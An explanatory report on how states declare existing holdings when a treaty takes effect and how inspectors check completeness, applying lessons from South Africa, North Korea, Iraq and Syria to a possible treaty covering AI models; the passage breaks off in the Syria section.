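# Declaring existing AI models when a treaty enters into force, and checking that the list is complete

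## What is an initial declaration, and what makes it complete?

An initial declaration is the first list of holdings that a state submits when a treaty starts to bind it. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties rely on such lists. A treaty that limits advanced AI would need one too, because many trained models would already exist. Each party would submit a list of its AI models on the day the treaty took effect, and the other parties would have to decide whether to believe it.

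A treaty binds its parties from the day it enters into force. That day often comes months or years after signature, once enough governments have ratified the text. The delay gives a government time to move anything it would rather not list.

Civil nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with initial declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material under agreements with states, calls its version the initial report. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines this as an official statement of all the nuclear material that an agreement covers, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. If that happens on 10 March, the report describes what the state held on 31 March and is due by 30 April. The agency uses this report to build a single inventory for the country. After that, it works largely from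 the state's reports of what it has gained and lost, and inspectors check the updated inventory.

The first list is the baseline for all later checks. Suppose an inspector finds a powerful model three years after the treaty enters into force. If the model is not on the list, that is evidence of a breach, whatever its owner was using it for. Without the list, it would be hard to tell whether the model is an old one that the treaty tolerates or a new one that it forbids.

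### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything on it is as described. It is complete if nothing that belongs on it is missing.

Inspectors test a list's correctness by visiting the listed items and examining them, and a random sample can reveal false entries. If ten of 100 entries are false, an inspector who examines twenty chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Inspectors can't calculate a similar chance for items missing from the list, because they don't know how many there are or where they are, and the only population they could sample is the whole country. To test completeness, they have to look for signs of missing items in evidence that does not come from the list, such as old production records, physical traces, foreign intelligence or the testimony of former workers.

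What counts as missing also depends on what the treaty requires. The IAEA treats material as undeclared only if the agreement obliged the state to declare it. The basic agreement does not apply its inspection procedures to uranium still in mining or ore processing, so a state's initial report can be complete without it. For AI, someone would similarly have to decide which models matter enough to declare, because very many do not.

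The IAEA learned in Iraq how much the distinction matters. Its model agreement of 1972 already covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook on the inspection system, reports that inspectors routinely visited the declared buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme partly in the buildings next to them, which routine inspections could not enter. The agency did not know about other sites at all until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1995 its board decided that inspections should also provide credible assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. A U.S. Department of Energy timeline (2021) calls this decision a reaffirmation, which is accurate about the legal text but overstates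 how much earlier inspections had done to look for undeclared activities.

States have also cheated mostly by omission. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, nobody has detected or reported a meaningful diversion of declared material, or misuse of a declared plant, under agreements linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that wanted weapons generally worked at secret sites with no connection to the declared ones. This record covers only detected cheating, and it may partly reflect how well inspection deters cheating at declared plants. Still, it suggests that a party with something to hide will leave it off the list rather than describe it falsely, because a listed item can be inspected.

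Even now, the IAEA often does not conclude that a state's declaration is complete. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, from Nuclear Engineering International, reports that for 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61 states with the same agreements, it concluded this only about declared material, even though inspectors have extra rights of access in these states and nuclear material gives off radiation. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for credible assurance, which leaves other governments to judge how much doubt they can accept.

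### Why an omission at the start lasts

Suppose a party has 41 models and declares 40. Over the next year it trains six new models, deletes four listed ones, and reports all ten changes, so the register grows from 40 entries to 42. Inspectors find 42 models and match each to its entry, but the party has 43, because the model it left out of the initial declaration is still missing from the register.

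The account will balance every year even if the initial declaration omitted some models. Let *D* be the number of models declared at the start, *u* the number omitted, *a* the reported additions and *r* the reported removals. Inspectors compare the book figure, *D* + *a* − *r*, with their count at the declared locations, which is also *D* + *a* − *r*. The *u* omitted models are in neither figure, so they never create a difference between the two.

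Nuclear accounting has the same limitation. The IAEA has states report a material balance, which takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with a physical count at the end. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". A difference of zero is good evidence that nobody has removed listed material, but it is no evidence about material that was never listed. Years of balanced accounts may even build confidence in a baseline that was false from the start.

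An omitted item can still come to light if the party slips it into a declared facility and creates a surplus, or if an informer talks. Inspectors can also check the opening figure by working out what the country should have had, as the IAEA did in South Africa with about fifteen years of plant records. Routine checks on changes don't do any of this, so somebody has to examine the initial declaration itself, which gets harder as records disappear and staff move on.

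### Models, weights and copies

An AI model of the kind a treaty would cover consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and some fairly ordinary software to run it. To train a model, a developer starts with nearly random weights, feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and has computers adjust the weights a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Developers save copies of the weights during training and at the end. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished product. One training project can therefore leave many files, and a treaty would have to specify which of them belong on the list.

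Governments worry most about frontier models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a panel of independent scientists, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The models that meet this definition change every few months, which is awkward for a legal text, so draft treaties tend to set limits by the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

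The measure is convenient but imperfect. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI verification can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) points out that better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. Some methods also make a model more capable without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A model that was below the threshold at entry into force could therefore matter more two years later.

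For a first list, the most important fact about AI is that a model is far harder to make than to possess. Making a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, a great deal of electricity and a skilled staff, but anyone with a copy of the file possesses the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model takes more equipment than storing it, but far less than training it.

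The maker and the possessor of a model can be different parties. A company that trained a model and then erased every copy made it but no longer possesses it. A university that downloaded a model with published weights possesses it without having made it, as does a spy service that stole a model. A customer who uses a model over the internet neither made nor possesses it, since the weights stay on the provider's machines.

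The nuclear comparison is weaker for transfers. When one country ships uranium to another, the sender's stock falls and the receiver's rises. The IAEA matches the two sides' records and sends states a quarterly list of the foreign shipments and receipts it could not match. Copying a model adds to the receiver's stock without reducing the sender's, so the sender's records show no missing quantity to investigate.

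Good security could limit the copying of models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult because inspectors would have to know about all of its use. The survey proposes keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre with security strong enough to stop them leaving. That might work well once the security is in place, but it cannot recover copies that left earlier, and an initial declaration has to account for those too.

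### Who would do the declaring

Companies hold most of the models, so a government that signs the treaty would have to collect information from them before it could submit its declaration.

Nuclear safeguards already work this way. Each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must run a national accounting system, and the IAEA expects domestic law to require records and reports from the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear plants in the United States, has a section headed "Initial inventory report" in its accounting rules for facilities. A nuclear regulator knows whom to ask because plants need licences. But keeping a file of model weights generally requires no licence, and the file may be on storage rented from somebody else.

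A government can identify the makers of AI models more easily than the possessors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a small number of companies have the computing power and resources to develop frontier AI, so a government could plausibly question all the makers on its territory in a few weeks. Possessors could include cloud customers, contractors, former employees, and foreign firms that keep a copy in a local data centre. A company may also have lost track of checkpoints from projects it abandoned. A government can therefore submit an incomplete list in good faith. The other parties would see the same gap whether the cause was ignorance or deceit, though they would probably want to respond differently to each.

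Governments also hold models, especially in military and intelligence services. The state knows quite well which models it has, but may have strong reasons not to disclose them.

The standard nuclear agreement covers activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. If an AI treaty used the same rule, both the United States and Ireland would have some claim to list an American company's model on a server in Ireland. Unless the treaty makes one of them responsible, each may assume that the other has listed it.

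Daley expects the same division of labour in any AI agreement. Governments would make the promise, but AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, spy agencies and export control officials would do much of the work, and they differ in what they want and what they need to hide. A laboratory that gives its government a full inventory is describing its most valuable property, knowing that some version of that inventory will go to a rival power.

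### Where things stand in late 2026

No treaty in force requires a state to list its AI models. The United States and China, whose lists would matter most, have only begun to talk. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that the two countries were planning their first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges between the two teams later that month as candid and constructive. Around Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence"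 where Beijing writes "AI". On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the dialogue was under way. The September commitments cover exchanging views and reporting incidents, but they do not oblige either side to tell the other what models it has.

Research on verification is further along than the diplomacy, and some of it now brings Chinese and Western researchers together. In one such collaboration, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

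Most of the detailed proposals concern future training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power check the notice before granting access. Daley's test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Daley argues that a monitoring system provides "information, not a warning" if it catches a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Every model that exists when the treaty enters into force will already have been trained, and many will have been copied.

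*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND-led study that proposes six layers of verification, gives the fullest treatment of omissions, but it is also about chips. It separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. The search involves accounting for all the work done in known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. The study covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. If the whole scheme worked from the first day of a treaty, the parties could be confident that nobody was secretly training a frontier model from then on. They might also catch someone running an undeclared old model on a very large scale. But a model that was finished the month before and then left on a drive, or run for a small group of users, would use too little computing to fall within the study's scope.

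## How did inspectors check South Africa's nuclear inventory?

During the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa enriched uranium at a plant that was not under international inspection and used part of the output to build six nuclear weapons. It then dismantled the weapons in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and declared its uranium to the IAEA, which had to decide whether the declaration was complete. According to VERTIC (2021), a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, this is the only practical attempt to verify how much material such an uninspected programme had produced.

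South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. The government submitted its initial report on 30 October, describing what it had held on 30 September. The IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, had asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete, and a special team of senior inspectors began work in November. The IAEA reported the results to the conference in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) and *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). On 24 March 1993, between the two reports, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up. The team therefore did its first round of checks while the weapons programme was still an official secret.

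### Balancing the uranium-235

Only 0.711% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors depend on. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, called the feed, into a small stream with a higher share of uranium-235 and a large stream with a lower share. It doesn't create any uranium-235 in the process. The small stream is the enriched product, and the large one is depleted uranium, which operators also call tails.

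South African engineers developed their own method of enriching uranium. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, they blew a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen into a small stationary tube, where it spun at high speed. The heavier part left through the side, and the lighter part, which contained more uranium-235, left through the ends. Each pass raised the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the engineers repeated the step through a long series of stages. All the country's highly enriched uranium (HEU), meaning uranium with at least 20% uranium-235, came from a single pilot plant near Pretoria called the Y-plant. A larger plant made only low-enriched fuel for a power station.

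Because a plant of this kind only sorts atoms, an inspector can test its books by addition. Let *F*, *P* and *T* be the weights of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and let *x* be the share of uranium-235 in each. Apart from losses and whatever is still in the pipes, the figures should satisfy

*F* × *x*(feed) = *P* × *x*(product) + *T* × *x*(tails).

If somebody has removed HEU without recording it, the right-hand side will be too small. The figures in this table are invented.

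| | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100,000 | 0.711% | 711 |
| Declared product | 250 | 90% | 225 |
| Tails, as measured | 99,750 | 0.45% | 449 |
| Apparently missing | | | 37 |

The operator may have hidden about 41 kg of 90% enriched uranium. But the same gap would appear if the operator had hidden nothing and the tails contained 0.487% uranium-235 instead of 0.45%. Comparing total weights does little to distinguish these explanations, since 41 kg is only 0.04% of the feed. In this example, the case for or against a hidden stock therefore depends on how accurately the uranium-235 content of the tails was measured.

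### Fifteen years of plant records

South Africa first offered the team the operating records of the Y-plant. The inspectors welcomed these but wanted more. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that ran the plants, agreed to supply accounting records for both enrichment plants, operating records for the larger one, figures on electricity use, and the history of uranium flows, including imports.

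The accounting records showed how much uranium had moved between facilities. The operating records showed which of the plant's stages were working, how operators had set them, and what went in and came out. A falsified output figure would have had to agree with all of these records. To hide an extra six months of production at the Y-plant, for example, somebody would have had to alter the stage logs, the feed and product registers and the electricity records to match. The electricity records began only in 1980, so inspectors could not use them to check the first two years of HEU production.

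The team checked a random selection from all the records for consistency, then went through the periods when output had changed. In August 1979, for example, the uranium gas reacted with hydrogen inside the plant, and operators withdrew no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. In 1986 the plant spent about six months making low-enriched uranium. The IAEA found the records consistent with each other and with the declared production.

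The IAEA says the records covered fifteen years, the working life of the Y-plant, which ran from the mid-1970s until it closed in 1990. People sometimes describe them as covering decades, and Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC, wrote that the exercise had to go back 20 years or more. Inspectors were lucky to have even fifteen years of records, because the safeguards agreement required a state to keep them for only five. If the AEC had kept only the last five years' records, inspectors arriving in November 1991 would have found nothing from before late 1986, though the plant had produced its first HEU in January 1978.

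Old records can still be forged, and *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of former inspectors' recollections compiled by the U.S. national laboratory PNNL, describes how the team tested for this. South Africa would not let the original records leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take some samples. Agencies from several countries, including the FBI, examined the samples and agreed on their dates. One inspector, who had reconstructed the plant's operations with a hand calculator, learned to recognise individual record keepers' habits and doubted that anyone could have faked them. This account relies on memory, and the laboratory tests covered only samples. But forging fifteen years of mutually consistent logs would have taken an enormous amount of work, and South Africa would have had to start before it knew what the inspectors would ask for.

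The team also measured the uranium itself, partly to check whether operators had fed the Y-plant with low-enriched uranium that South Africa had imported in 1981. Another plant had already done much of the enrichment, so the Y-plant could have made far more HEU from this uranium than from the same weight of natural uranium. A calculation that assumed natural feed would have missed the extra output. The team found no sign in the samples that operators had done this.

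### The apparent discrepancy

The inspectors' uranium-235 balance for the Y-plant did not close. The 1992 report calls this an "apparent discrepancy" but does not give its size. The AEC had measured its enriched product carefully but had no formal programme for controlling measurements of the depleted uranium, which its managers thought nearly worthless. The inspectors also left the AEC's own yearly figures for missing material out of their evaluation, because accountants had used them mainly for financial control and managers had been unwilling to stop production so that staff could drain the equipment and measure what was inside.

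The neglected tails contained far more uranium-235 than the HEU. They were stored in steel cylinders. Stumpf gives the number of cylinders as more than 270. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994), an independent estimate from the Natural Resources Defense Council, gives it as about 600. Operators had typically filled each cylinder in five or six layers without mixing them. The uranium-235 content of the tails had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years, so a sample from one layer might not represent the rest.

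According to Cochran, the Y-plant left about 370,600 kg of tails with an average of 0.456% uranium-235, and the standard deviation of that average was 0.071 percentage points. Multiplying the weight by two standard deviations gives an uncertainty of 526 kg of uranium-235. Cochran's best estimate of the uranium-235 in the weapons-usable product was 758 kg, so inspectors using the material balance alone could establish only that the true figure was probably between about 230 and 1,280 kg. The 526 kg uncertainty is enough uranium-235 for ten additional weapons of the South African design.

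The AEC had said publicly that the uncertainty was more than five times as large as the discrepancy, from which Cochran inferred a discrepancy of 88 to 105 kg, or about two weapons' worth. The AEC said the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran objected that this did not follow from the uncertainty, because a more accurate measurement might show more uranium-235 in the tails, which would shrink the discrepancy, or less, which would widen it. Cochran recommended measuring the tails again. This analysis used figures that South Africa had released in July 1993, before the IAEA's second report.

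The objection is valid, since a large margin of error can make a gap unremarkable without explaining it. But the inspectors also looked for an explanation. They made four more visits after the 1992 report, questioned AEC officials, and went back through the records of particular operating periods and shutdowns since the plant started. According to the IAEA, the clarifications they obtained substantially reduced the discrepancy. The 1993 report says it is "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 in the plant's output was consistent with the feed. It does not give the size of the remaining gap, so outsiders have to trust the agency's judgement of it.

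### How much the plant could have made

The team also tested the HEU figure without relying on the tails. It worked out the most HEU that the Y-plant could have produced and compared this with the declaration. If the declared amount is close to that maximum, the plant can't have produced a large secret stock as well, wherever it might be hidden.

The hard part is getting the bound low enough to be useful. Engineers measure a plant's capacity in separative work units, which measure how much sorting it can do. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that design improvements raised the Y-plant's potential to 20,000 units a year, and calculates that 10,000 units would yield about 60 kg of 90% enriched uranium. At full potential the plant could therefore have made 120 kg a year, or about 1,150 kg over the roughly nine and a half years it produced HEU. Its actual output was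 much lower. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) puts it at 993 kg with an average enrichment of 68%, which contains as much uranium-235 as 750 kg at 90%. An inspector who knew only the plant's potential would have had to allow for another 400 kg at 90%, enough for seven weapons.

Operating records lower the bound because they show when the plant was idle, which stages were out of service, and when it was making something else. The Y-plant also lost output to chemical reactions peculiar to its gas mixture and building materials. Claims of such losses need careful checking, since a government with something to hide would want to exaggerate them. The AEC gave the inspectors copies of several thousand operating records and of technical reports on these reactions written during the plant's working life. Reports from that time are better evidence than an explanation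 written for the inspectors afterwards.

The IAEA again wrote only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amounts of HEU the plant could have produced "are consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". It did not publish the calculation.

A capacity bound applies to only one plant, so it cannot rule out a second, secret one. To check for secret plants, the team relied on visits and outside information. It visited every place it asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed, and both reports say the agency had no information suggesting undeclared facilities.

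### What the inspectors could not check

The AEC refused to identify the foreign suppliers of uranium that it had imported outside international inspection, and it withheld the shipping documents. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in the inspections, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had been under sanctions and that disclosure could have led to prosecutions. Kelley thinks the restriction was reasonable and says it did not prevent a resolution. But some of the Y-plant's natural uranium came from abroad until 1979, and the inspectors could not check that part of the feed against suppliers' paperwork. This mattered because South Africa could have hidden some of the plant's enriched uranium by understating the feed.

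Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium supplied to the weapons programme for experimental devices. The AEC and Armscor, the state arms company that made most of the weapons, told inspectors that they had regarded it as ordinary metal. Inspectors could measure the uranium that was returned, but had no figure for the amount supplied to compare it with. The IAEA said only that it saw no indication that substantial amounts were unaccounted for.

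Most of the weapons programme's classified documents had also been destroyed. The president ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before the public announcement. The most important check was still possible because the dismantling records for the weapons' HEU parts survived and were detailed enough to compare with the AEC's accounts. The team concluded from its audit that all the HEU supplied to the programme had been returned before the safeguards agreement took effect. Even so, Kelley's list of mistakes for future disarmament to avoid begins with destroying evidence before anyone has analysed it.

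In 1991 South Africa said that the Y-plant had produced and used about 921 kg of HEU. Albright's total is 993 kg. The 72 kg difference consists of scrap, residues in filters and traps, and revised estimates, some of which were not in the initial declaration. More material was later found in thousands of waste drums at the Pelindaba nuclear centre. PNNL's former inspectors remember that the drums stood in rows on a hill full of cobras, and that a random sample was hard to get because it might include the last drum in the last row.

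Strictly speaking, the first list was incomplete. But the additions Albright describes came from the known plant and its waste, and the 72 kg contained only about 30 kg of uranium-235, scattered through material that was hard to recover. Although the inspectors could not have shown that the list was accurate to the kilogram, they could make a good case that it did not leave out a hidden stock of weapons-grade metal, which was what other governments most wanted to know.

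### A complete inventory with an incomplete history

By September 1992, six months before de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA had reported "no evidence" that the material inventory in South Africa's initial report "was incomplete", although South Africa had not yet told the agency about the weapons. The inventory could be complete without mentioning them because it covered what the country held on 30 September 1991, and the weapons no longer existed by then. South Africa had melted down their uranium and returned the last of it to the AEC on the night of 5 September, ten days before the agreement took effect. The initial report listed this uranium but not its earlier use in weapons, which the agreement did not require South Africa to disclose.

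Stumpf defends the silence by arguing that the treaty applies only from the date of accession and that the conference had asked only about materials and facilities. This argument is legally correct. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the government also kept silent because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

The inspectors suspected a weapons programme anyway. The declared stock included a large quantity of weapons-grade metal, more than fuel for the country's research reactor could explain, according to one of PNNL's former inspectors. The agency did not disclose this suspicion, as its confidentiality rules required. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the 1992 report mentions no sign of a weapons programme.

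In 1992, acting on information they had received, the inspectors asked to see the test site at Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor at one side. Their hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples, and the IAEA reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there.

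That was true, because South Africa never carried out a test. But according to the 1993 report, engineers had completed two shafts for underground tests at Vastrap in 1976 and 1977, which the earlier report does not mention. Stumpf says South Africa built a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987, when officials returned to inspect it. The building the inspectors saw fits this description, so they had probably stood beside a test shaft without knowing it. The omission did not affect the inventory, since an empty shaft contains no nuclear material.

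Still, the history helped inspectors check the inventory. Once South Africa had disclosed the programme, they could interview the people who ran it and compare Armscor's records with the AEC's. Those drafting an AI treaty would similarly have to decide whether parties must declare only the models they hold or also those they made in the past.

The IAEA took much longer to reach its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful use. Kelley reports that the agency officially finished checking the correctness of the initial report by 1995 but first drew the broader conclusion for 2010, nineteen years after it received that report. Work on some of the HEU waste continued until 2012. The agency draws the broader conclusion only for states that have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and South Africa did not accept one until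 2002, so the length of the delay does not show how much the agency doubted the initial report.

### Why the check worked

Inspectors had very little to check compared with what a larger nuclear power would have to declare. One plant had made all the HEU, so a small team could spend most of two years on its logbooks. Kelley estimates that checking the enrichment figures took hundreds of person-days. A country with a dozen such plants would have needed many times the effort, and an unexplained gap at any of them could have cast doubt on the total.

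Uranium also suits this kind of accounting because inspectors can weigh it and measure its isotopes, and a given amount of feed can yield only a limited amount of product. For AI models, only the computing used in training might allow a similar balance.

The records survived by luck, not because the law required it, and there may not be much left for anyone who wants to repeat the exercise. According to Kelley, in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them. One former inspector remembers burning truckloads of the weapons programme's papers in the desert to keep the designs from spreading.

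Above all, the government wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had already given up its weapons and hoped to end its international isolation, so it gained more from being believed than from hiding a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Stumpf describes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". Three IAEA officials, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, wrote that the nuclear programme was so large that inspectors needed wide cooperation to enter closed plants and use their archives. Without that access, inspectors would have had to rely much more on physical traces and foreign intelligence. Still, Stumpf complained of unnecessary international pressure during the investigation and thought it could have derailed the process in other circumstances.

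## What happened where records were missing or false?

South Africa's government had kept its plant records and wanted the inspectors to succeed. North Korea, Iraq and Syria also gave inspectors an initial list of their holdings, but none of the three lists was reliable. The United States' plutonium accounts still do not balance, even though it had no inspectors to deceive.

### North Korea, 1992

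North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. On 4 May, the government submitted its initial report, in which it declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes. The government said technicians had extracted the plutonium in a single run in March 1990, from the damaged fuel rods of a small reactor at Yongbyon.

Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. To recover it, workers at a reprocessing plant dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves highly radioactive waste. IAEA inspectors began visiting the Yongbyon plant in May 1992. They wiped surfaces around the equipment with cloths and took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and laboratories measured the isotopes.

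These measurements can date plutonium. Some of it is plutonium-241, half of which decays every 14.3 years, turning into another element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero on the day of separation. After *t* years, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is

2^(*t*/14.3) − 1.

The table applies this formula to samples measured in the middle of 1992.

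| Date of separation | Age (years) | Americium-241 atoms per 100 of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | 3.3 | 17 |
| March 1990 | 2.3 | 12 |
| Early 1991 | 1.3 | 6 |

Plutonium separated in a single run should all have had the same age, but the inspectors found ages that corresponded to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Poor chemistry could have made plutonium look too old by leaving some americium in it. It could not have made plutonium look too young, but purifying the 1990 batch again a year later would have.

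The waste gave the inspectors a separate test. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer builds up more of the isotope plutonium-240. Some plutonium always ends up in the waste, and because chemical processing does not separate isotopes, it has the same isotope mix as the plutonium recovered in that run. At Yongbyon, the plutonium in the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so the plant had also processed other fuel, and the inspectors had not seen the plutonium recovered from it.

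The inspectors could not work out from this how much plutonium was missing. Outside estimates ranged from very little to more than 10 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites near the plant that looked like waste stores, and samples from them might have narrowed the range. North Korea said the sites were military and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection. By Kelley's count, it has used this power only twice in some 50 years, the other time being in Romania in 1992. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

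The reactor's fuel could still have helped to settle the question. If the roughly 8,000 rods in the core had been there since 1986, North Korea could not have reprocessed an earlier full load. If operators had replaced them in 1989, the rods would show about three years' less use. The IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions and measure them. In May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded the core quickly without allowing this, and mixed the rods so that nobody could work out where each had been. Without the positions, inspectors could no longer use the isotopes in the fuel to reconstruct the reactor's history.

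An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the plant and postponed for years the dispute over the initial report. The agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The IAEA never verified the 1992 declaration.

In 2008 North Korea gave American diplomats about 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon to support a new plutonium declaration. According to press reports at the time, American laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium on the paper. North Korea was then denying that it had an enrichment programme. The particles could have come from imported equipment, so they did not prove that it had one. Two years later, North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

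### Iraq after 1991

Iraq's case is almost the reverse, because its final denial was largely true. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq fifteen days to list its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and nuclear-weapons material. Iraq's April 1991 list understated its chemical weapons and missiles and left out its biological programme. Iraq also denied having a nuclear weapons programme.

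That summer, Iraqi officials secretly destroyed much of what they had left off the list, apparently to get rid of the evidence without admitting that the declaration had been false. They kept few records of the destruction, discarded many older papers, and did not invite inspectors. When Iraq admitted to part of this in 1992, inspectors had to establish how much there had been and whether all of it was gone.

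UN inspectors came closest to a complete accounting with Iraq's missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union, so the starting number did not depend on Iraq's own statements. Destroyed missiles also leave engines and other metal parts that people can dig up and count. By the end of the 1990s, the inspectors had accounted for 817 of the missiles.

Biological weapons were much harder to account for, because Iraq had made the agents itself and nobody outside the country knew how much. Inspectors first made progress through foreign suppliers' records, which showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals, the supposed users, needed a tiny fraction of that, and inspectors could not trace about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's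 son-in-law defected the next month, Iraq also admitted putting them into weapons and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm.

Iraq eventually declared about 8,500 litres of anthrax, which it said it had destroyed in 1991. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors when they returned in late 2002, told the Security Council in January 2003 that there was no convincing evidence of the destruction. Blix also described an Iraqi air force document that recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, whereas Iraq had declared using 19,500 in those years. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. They might have been hidden, or the original declaration might have been wrong.

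In February 2003 Iraqi officials suggested testing the soil where they had poured away anthrax and the chemicals used to make the nerve agent VX. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could work out the quantities so many years later. A test might confirm that somebody had dumped anthrax there, but it would not distinguish 8,500 litres from 5,000.

The nuclear inspectors were in a better position, because making bomb material takes large plants that are hard to hide from inspectors who can go anywhere. Kelley, who took part, writes that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 and that the IAEA could thoroughly document that Iraq had no nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded that March. One of Kelley's lessons is that some governments may refuse to accept even a successful disarmament.

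After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country for the weapons. It could visit any site, question captured officials and read the government's files. Its main report, which Charles Duelfer delivered in September 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. The team judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

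The survey also helped explain why Iraq's story had been so unconvincing. Iraqi scientists told the Americans that in 1991 they had dumped some of the anthrax close to one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. They had never told the UN inspectors because they feared what Saddam would do if he found out. The declaration therefore gave a false account of a destruction that had really happened, and inspectors who noticed it was false had good reason to suspect that the anthrax still existed.

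Even the survey did not find everything. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. The weapons dated from before 1991, many were corroded, and they were not evidence of a hidden arsenal. But they show that a search by an occupying army can miss many physical objects.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

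Syria denied having chemical weapons until 2013. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, and submitted its first declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance. According to *Statement by the Director-General of the OPCW, Ambassador Fernando Arias* (Arias, 2024), a joint OPCW-UN mission then removed all the declared weapons, which were destroyed abroad under OPCW supervision. The mission finished in September 2014 and was a success on the narrow question of whether what Syria had declared was correct.

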